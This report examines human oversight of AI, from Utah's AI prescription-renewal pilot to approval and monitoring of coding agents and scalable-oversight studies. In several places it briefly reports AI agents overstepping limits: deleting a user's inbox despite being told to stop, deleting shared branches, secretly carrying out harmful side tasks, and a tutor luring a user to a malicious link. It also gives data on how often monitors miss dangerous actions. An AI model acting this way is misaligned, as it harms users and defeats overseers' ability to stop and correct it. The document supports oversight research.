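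Under the proposal Bergman described to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, an AI would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam and any relevant specialist exams. It would then see patients under supervision, as junior doctors do, while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, a new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight would license it for a defined set of tasks in a particular setting, such as taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing. The licence would expire after a year or two unless the office renewed it. Hospitals would have to test the AI on their own patients, and Bergman cites the Epic sepsis model to show why. Bressman, Shachar and Stern had already raised the idea of licensing in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025),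 in response to a bill in Congress that would let AI prescribe without human sign-off.

The exams are the weakest part of the proposal. They consist of the tidy cases that critics of the JAMA essay complain about, and an AI can pass them without being able to get a reliable history from a confused patient. The supervised period is a much better test, but it needs a good standard for judging the AI's answers. If an AI is more accurate than the clinicians who review it, many of their disagreements will result from the clinicians' mistakes, and a licensing office that scored the AI on how often clinicians agreed with it would penalise it for correct answers.

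Bergman argues for autonomous AI mainly because doctors are scarce. AI that assists doctors can only help a clinic's existing doctors treat more patients, while AI that works alone could treat people in a rural area that has lost nearly all of its physicians, where patients may wait weeks for an appointment or drive for hours. For those patients, the AI only has to be better than no care, which is much easier than being better than a doctor who uses AI. Current systems may already meet that standard for routine problems.

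### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has gone furthest towards letting an AI prescribe. State and federal laws don't normally allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal drug regulator has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask an AI made by Doctronic to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI checks the person's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, and approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. It can't start or change a treatment or renew controlled drugs. The roughly 190 permitted drugs include antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners.

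Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of physician review for prescription renewals. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews each one afterwards. From then on, physicians check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked for the programme's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions, and that without it patients can stay on outdated treatment for years. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said the programme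 was already safe because a licensed physician reviewed every decision. That was a fair answer for the time being, but the programme is meant to find out whether the state can remove that review.

The programme was still in its first phase in August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so Utah has no results yet for AI prescribing without a physician's approval. The only results so far are for how often physicians agreed with the AI in the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed in 91 percent of those. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed the remaining 28 percent of cases to a physician, who considered this overly cautious about a third of the time. In 1,000 requests, that is about 65 renewals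 that a physician would have held back and 87 unnecessary referrals.

Doctronic's data also include a more favorable figure, that 97 percent of the recommended renewals were approved by at least one physician. But a second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the approval rate. A second physician would probably have questioned some of the renewals the first approved. According to slides from the State of Utah, the state told the board that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. If so, much of the 9 percent may be ordinary variation between doctors.

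The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a recent fall, the reviewing physician wouldn't know about it either. The state has since started an independent evaluation. The state's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, written about three months into the programme, reports no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet.

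The early phases also include too few patients to rule out rare harm. If the AI made no serious errors with 250 patients, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2 percent. If it made none with 1,250 patients, the rate could still be as high as about one in 400, which would affect many people in a service meant to handle routine renewals across a state. The AI may also change over time. A founder of Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune it to approve more renewals. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the Stanford health-law scholar Michelle Mello warns that vendors can often make significant changes after approval with much less scrutiny.

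The agreement handles accountability oddly. Each renewal can carry the name of a Doctronic physician, and the state promises not to discipline that physician for relying on the AI, as long as the physician doesn't deal with the patient directly. Patients can still sue the company, and the state says it has updated the terms to clarify liability. But in the later phases, the physician named on most prescriptions may never have looked at them. Parsons and Rodman would hardly call that ownership, and naming the company would be more honest.

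Utah also has no comparison between the AI's renewals and ordinary care. Doctronic's proposal says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, the physician's authorisation that the board wants to protect may often be a formality, and an AI that asks every patient about side effects could be safer even if it sometimes misses something. The state could find out by having independent physicians score a random sample of ordinary renewals alongside the AI's, without knowing which were which.

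## What does this mean for human oversight of advanced AI?

A prescription renewal is a single decision that a physician can check against one patient's record. AI agents are systems that use tools to take actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. They are harder to check because they may take hundreds of steps before anyone sees a result. Software developers were among the first to use agents on a large scale, so much of the evidence on how people oversee them comes from programming.

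Much of what weakens review in hospitals and insurance companies also weakens review of AI coding agents. Developers get a long stream of requests, nearly all harmless, and checking each one is tedious. Unlike the judges, who used their discretion to limit the influence of a risk score, developers often limit the oversight itself. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25 percent of interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, started with permission checks switched off. About half of the people who used it from the command line had written rules that let certain commands run without asking. Officially a person approved the agent's commands, but in practice the work often went ahead without approval, which is close to what Meyer and Rowan meant by decoupling.

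Other lessons apply less well to AI agents. A judge can compare a single score with the defendant's file, but an agent's mistake may lie in step 140 of 200 and never show in the finished work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out that an agent can expose secrets by reading a file without leaving a trace in the code it writes. Reviewers may also lack the time or knowledge to check the work. Of the 203 developers they surveyed, 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code, and about half found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. An agent may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute warns more generally, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

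### Approving an agent's actions

By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before running commands or changing files. Users approved 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't show that users were careless.

Anthropic tested people's attention more directly. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. Anthropic's automated check, an AI classifier that reviews actions before the agent carries them out, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent). Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

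Adding the testers' review to the automated check would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, because the testers caught just six of the 116 commands the check missed. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the check's, so the commands the AI missed were apparently harder for people as well.

The difference matters more for an agent than for a single decision, because the risks add up over many steps. If an agent takes 200 steps and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful step is about 18 percent. A person who catches 14 percent of harmful steps lowers the chance that any go uncaught to about 16 percent, while a check that catches 89 percent lowers it to about 2 percent.

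Anthropic sells the product, and it published these results to explain why the automated check would become the default. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. But the automated check also did better in data from real use. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

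People did much better in another experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately blocked about 60 percent of those seven, while an automated reviewer blocked about 54 percent. They probably did better than Anthropic's testers partly because they had only 18 actions to review, and more than a third of those went beyond the request. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a long run of harmless ones, which is closer to what real users face.

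Yan also let people set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The group with rules blocked only about 40 percent of the overreach, even though setting rules in advance seems like a good way to save attention for the decisions that matter. For 114 of the 140 rules, people chose "ask", which postponed the decision. They then approved much of what they were asked about. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a person's approval.

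According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version of the automated check missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions that agents had actually attempted at the company. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic concedes that the check arguably makes oversight worse for someone who reviews every action carefully, though the available data suggest that few people do.

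### Erosion or a better use of attention?

Experienced users let agents work without approval more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt them more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while people with about 750 did so in more than 40 percent. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns (a turn is the agent's work from a user's instruction until it stops), and experienced users did so in about 9 percent.

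Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving every step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data more cautiously, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

The more skeptical reading seems closer to the evidence. Some increase in interruptions is almost automatic, because users who approve each command can steer the agent by refusing one, while those who have turned approvals off have to interrupt it. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with catching mistakes. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32 percent of them, but interrupted at other times because the agent was slow or they already had enough help. People who reach 750 sessions presumably like the tool, so they may have trusted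 it more from the beginning.

Developers also don't seem to make up for hasty approvals with other checks. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. That difference could have been due to chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they reported no greater use of safeguards. Only 20 percent of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

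Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users may hear about more problems. All of this is self-reported, and developers may not remember accurately what they approved.

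Still, people seem to be attentive where their judgment is more useful. Claude Code users rejected 3 percent of permission requests but 39 percent of the plans the agent showed them before starting work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 percent of developers had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34 percent had done so because it was about to run a risky command. Developers know what they want better than the agent does, which helps them judge a plan but not a request to run one obscure command.

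The change is therefore partly a loss of oversight and partly a better use of attention. People do stop reading individual commands, which probably does little harm where an automated check catches far more than they would. They still monitor the direction of the work, but there is little sign that they use the time saved to look for the check's mistakes. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that with its automated reviewer, only about 7 percent of chats interrupt the user even once. People might read such rare requests more carefully, or they might be so used to things going well that they approve these too. None of these studies tested which happens.

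A tool that learns from a user's approvals can also make the erosion permanent. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so permission systems shouldn't treat them as stable preferences. If a developer approves 50 deletions at the end of a long day and the tool then stops requesting approval for deletions, the developer loses a safeguard without having chosen to give it up.

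### Supervising a more capable system

A competent developer could judge most of these commands by reading them carefully, but sometimes a reviewer can't judge the work even with full attention. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are. One method breaks a hard task into parts small enough for a person to check. In another, called debate, AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, in the hope that people can recognise a flaw once an opponent points it out, even if they would never have found it. Both methods rely on the assumption that checking work is easier than doing it.

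With simple help, at least, people recognise an AI's correct answers better than its errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, participants saw the AI's two leading answers to the 122 low-confidence questions. They took its suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right, and still took it 61 percent of the time when it was wrong.

On the questions the AI got wrong, people who rejected its suggestion still found the right answer only 28.9 percent of the time. Those who accepted it were right 22 percent of the time, presumably because one of the two answers on the screen was sometimes correct. Not knowing the right answer matters less for overseeing agents than for diagnosis, because a supervisor can block a harmful action without knowing what the agent should have done instead. But the supervisor still has to notice that something is wrong, and most of these participants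 apparently didn't, though experts might do considerably better.

The study also tested a version of breaking tasks into parts, in which the AI divided each question, answered the parts it was confident about, and passed the rest to people. For questions that required looking up several facts, the final answers were right 55 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for people alone and 30 percent for the AI alone. This is synergy, although the result comes from no more than 30 questions.

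The method failed completely when the task was to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. The AI that prepared the parts produced ten questions about gardening and none about the tutor's behaviour. A person could have answered all ten correctly without learning anything about the link. There were only a few such conversations, and the researchers suggest that better instructions to the AI could fix the fault. But the failure shows a risk for any overseer who relies on an AI to decide what needs checking.

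Unaided judgment of suspicious behaviour wasn't reliable either. One set of questions used records of agents doing office work, some of them secretly carrying out a second, harmful task. People answered 42 percent of these questions correctly, and the AI 58 percent. About two-thirds of the agents in the full set were carrying out a harmful task, so an overseer who called every agent suspicious would probably have beaten both.

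### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can already rely on proofs they could not have written themselves. A proof-checking program such as Lean accepts a proof, written in a formal language, only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Mathematicians have to trust the small part of the program that applies those rules, but not the AI that wrote the proof. Checking each step is mechanical, so it requires no talent and isn't affected by fatigue. In terms of the override formula, a sound checker rejects every invalid proof and no valid one, which no human reviewer could match.

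Suppose a mathematician asks an AI about shapes like cut gemstones, but in many dimensions. The mathematician wants to know whether it is always possible to get from any corner to any other by following a fairly small number of edges. The AI answers that some shapes require long routes, and it writes a formal proof too long for anyone to follow. If Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, accepts the proof, the mathematician can rely on it without following it.

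Lean can confirm that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people must still check that the formal statement matches what they meant. If the formal definition of an edge accidentally left some edges out, walks would look longer than they are, and Lean could accept a flawless proof of a statement irrelevant to the mathematician's question. To rule this out, someone who understands the subject has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. This is usually far less work than following the proof, and it doesn't require the ability to find one.

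Most of what agents do has no such statement to check. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code. The agent built a list of branches on the shared server and tried to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A program could verify that the agent deleted every branch on its list, but not that the list was the one the user had in mind. To write a complete specification, the user would have had to anticipate the problem.

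### Three jobs for a human overseer

The mathematical example shows that oversight consists of separate jobs, though people usually treat them as one. Lean, a proof checker, catches errors in a proof, while people choose which theorem is worth proving and check that the formal statement expresses it. People overseeing an agent also need to keep the ability to stop it or reverse what it has done.

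Of the overseer's jobs, catching errors depends most on human accuracy. Under the override formula, the overseer can be less accurate than the AI overall but has to be good at telling its wrong outputs from its right ones. People who know something the AI doesn't can still do this. People without such knowledge may add little, as with the testers who caught six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed.

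Green's objection that human oversight can do harm by making a faulty system look safe also applies when people approve an AI's commands. That is a good reason to stop asking them to approve every command. But if an automated check takes over, people still have to test it, because another AI may share its blind spots. They can do this by planting errors and reviewing random samples, which takes much less time than approving everything.

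Choosing goals doesn't require people to predict the world better than the AI. In most of the cases Anthropic examined where its automated check wrongly allowed an action, the check had correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a request to tidy up as permission to overwrite the project's history. More knowledge of software wouldn't have settled that question, because the answer depended on what the user wanted.

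However, people are not always good at choosing goals. They ask for things without foreseeing the consequences, and an AI may come to predict better than they can which results they will be happy with a year later. They also apply some bad values, as when the Virginia judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. And if a plan is too technical for a person to understand, their approval is another nominal sign-off.

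These are strong reasons for an AI to explain what a goal would involve before anyone adopts it, and even to argue against it, but weaker reasons to let the AI choose. A prediction that someone will be happy with a result is a claim about that person, who should be able to correct it. Better forecasts also can't settle whose wishes should count when people want different things. A hospital and its patients may agree on what a treatment would do and still disagree about whether to pay for it.

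The power to stop an AI system can be valuable even if the person who holds it is usually wrong. Suppose that stopping a harmless run wastes one hour, while letting a destructive run finish destroys 1,000 hours of work. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of destruction is above about one in 1,000. A person who is wrong in 99 stops out of 100 would waste 99 hours but still save 1,000 hours of work.

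Human oversight works only if people can stop the system. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and carried on when told to stop. The researcher had judged the situation correctly, but nothing enforced the instructions given in the chat. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that people need to know that systems are doing what they intend and to be able to intervene when they are not. The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to let overseers stop them, but this will be of little use if overseers learn of a problem too late.

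Stopping a system also does more harm as people come to depend on it. Suppose an AI manages insulin doses for a whole hospital, and few of the staff remember how to do it. Switching it off might then harm patients even if the suspicion was reasonable. In the earlier example, if a needless stop wasted 100 hours instead of one, stopping would be worthwhile only when the chance of destruction was above about 9 percent. Human accuracy matters little when a needless stop does little harm, but here the overseer would have to be much better at recognising trouble.

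The people who build and install these systems partly control how much would be lost by stopping them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, rather than treating it as an inevitable result of the agent's capabilities. A hospital could likewise keep enough trained staff to take over the insulin doses, though it would be paying for skills it hoped never to need. When Wu and colleagues' survey asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents with firm limits, visible actions or a way to undo those actions.

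People can also sometimes undo an agent's actions afterwards instead of approving them beforehand. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of agents' actions through its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In principle, people could approve just those actions and let the agent do the rest. But the estimate relies on an AI's classification of single actions, and a series of reversible steps may be hard to undo once other work depends on it. Someone also has to notice a mistake while it can still be undone.
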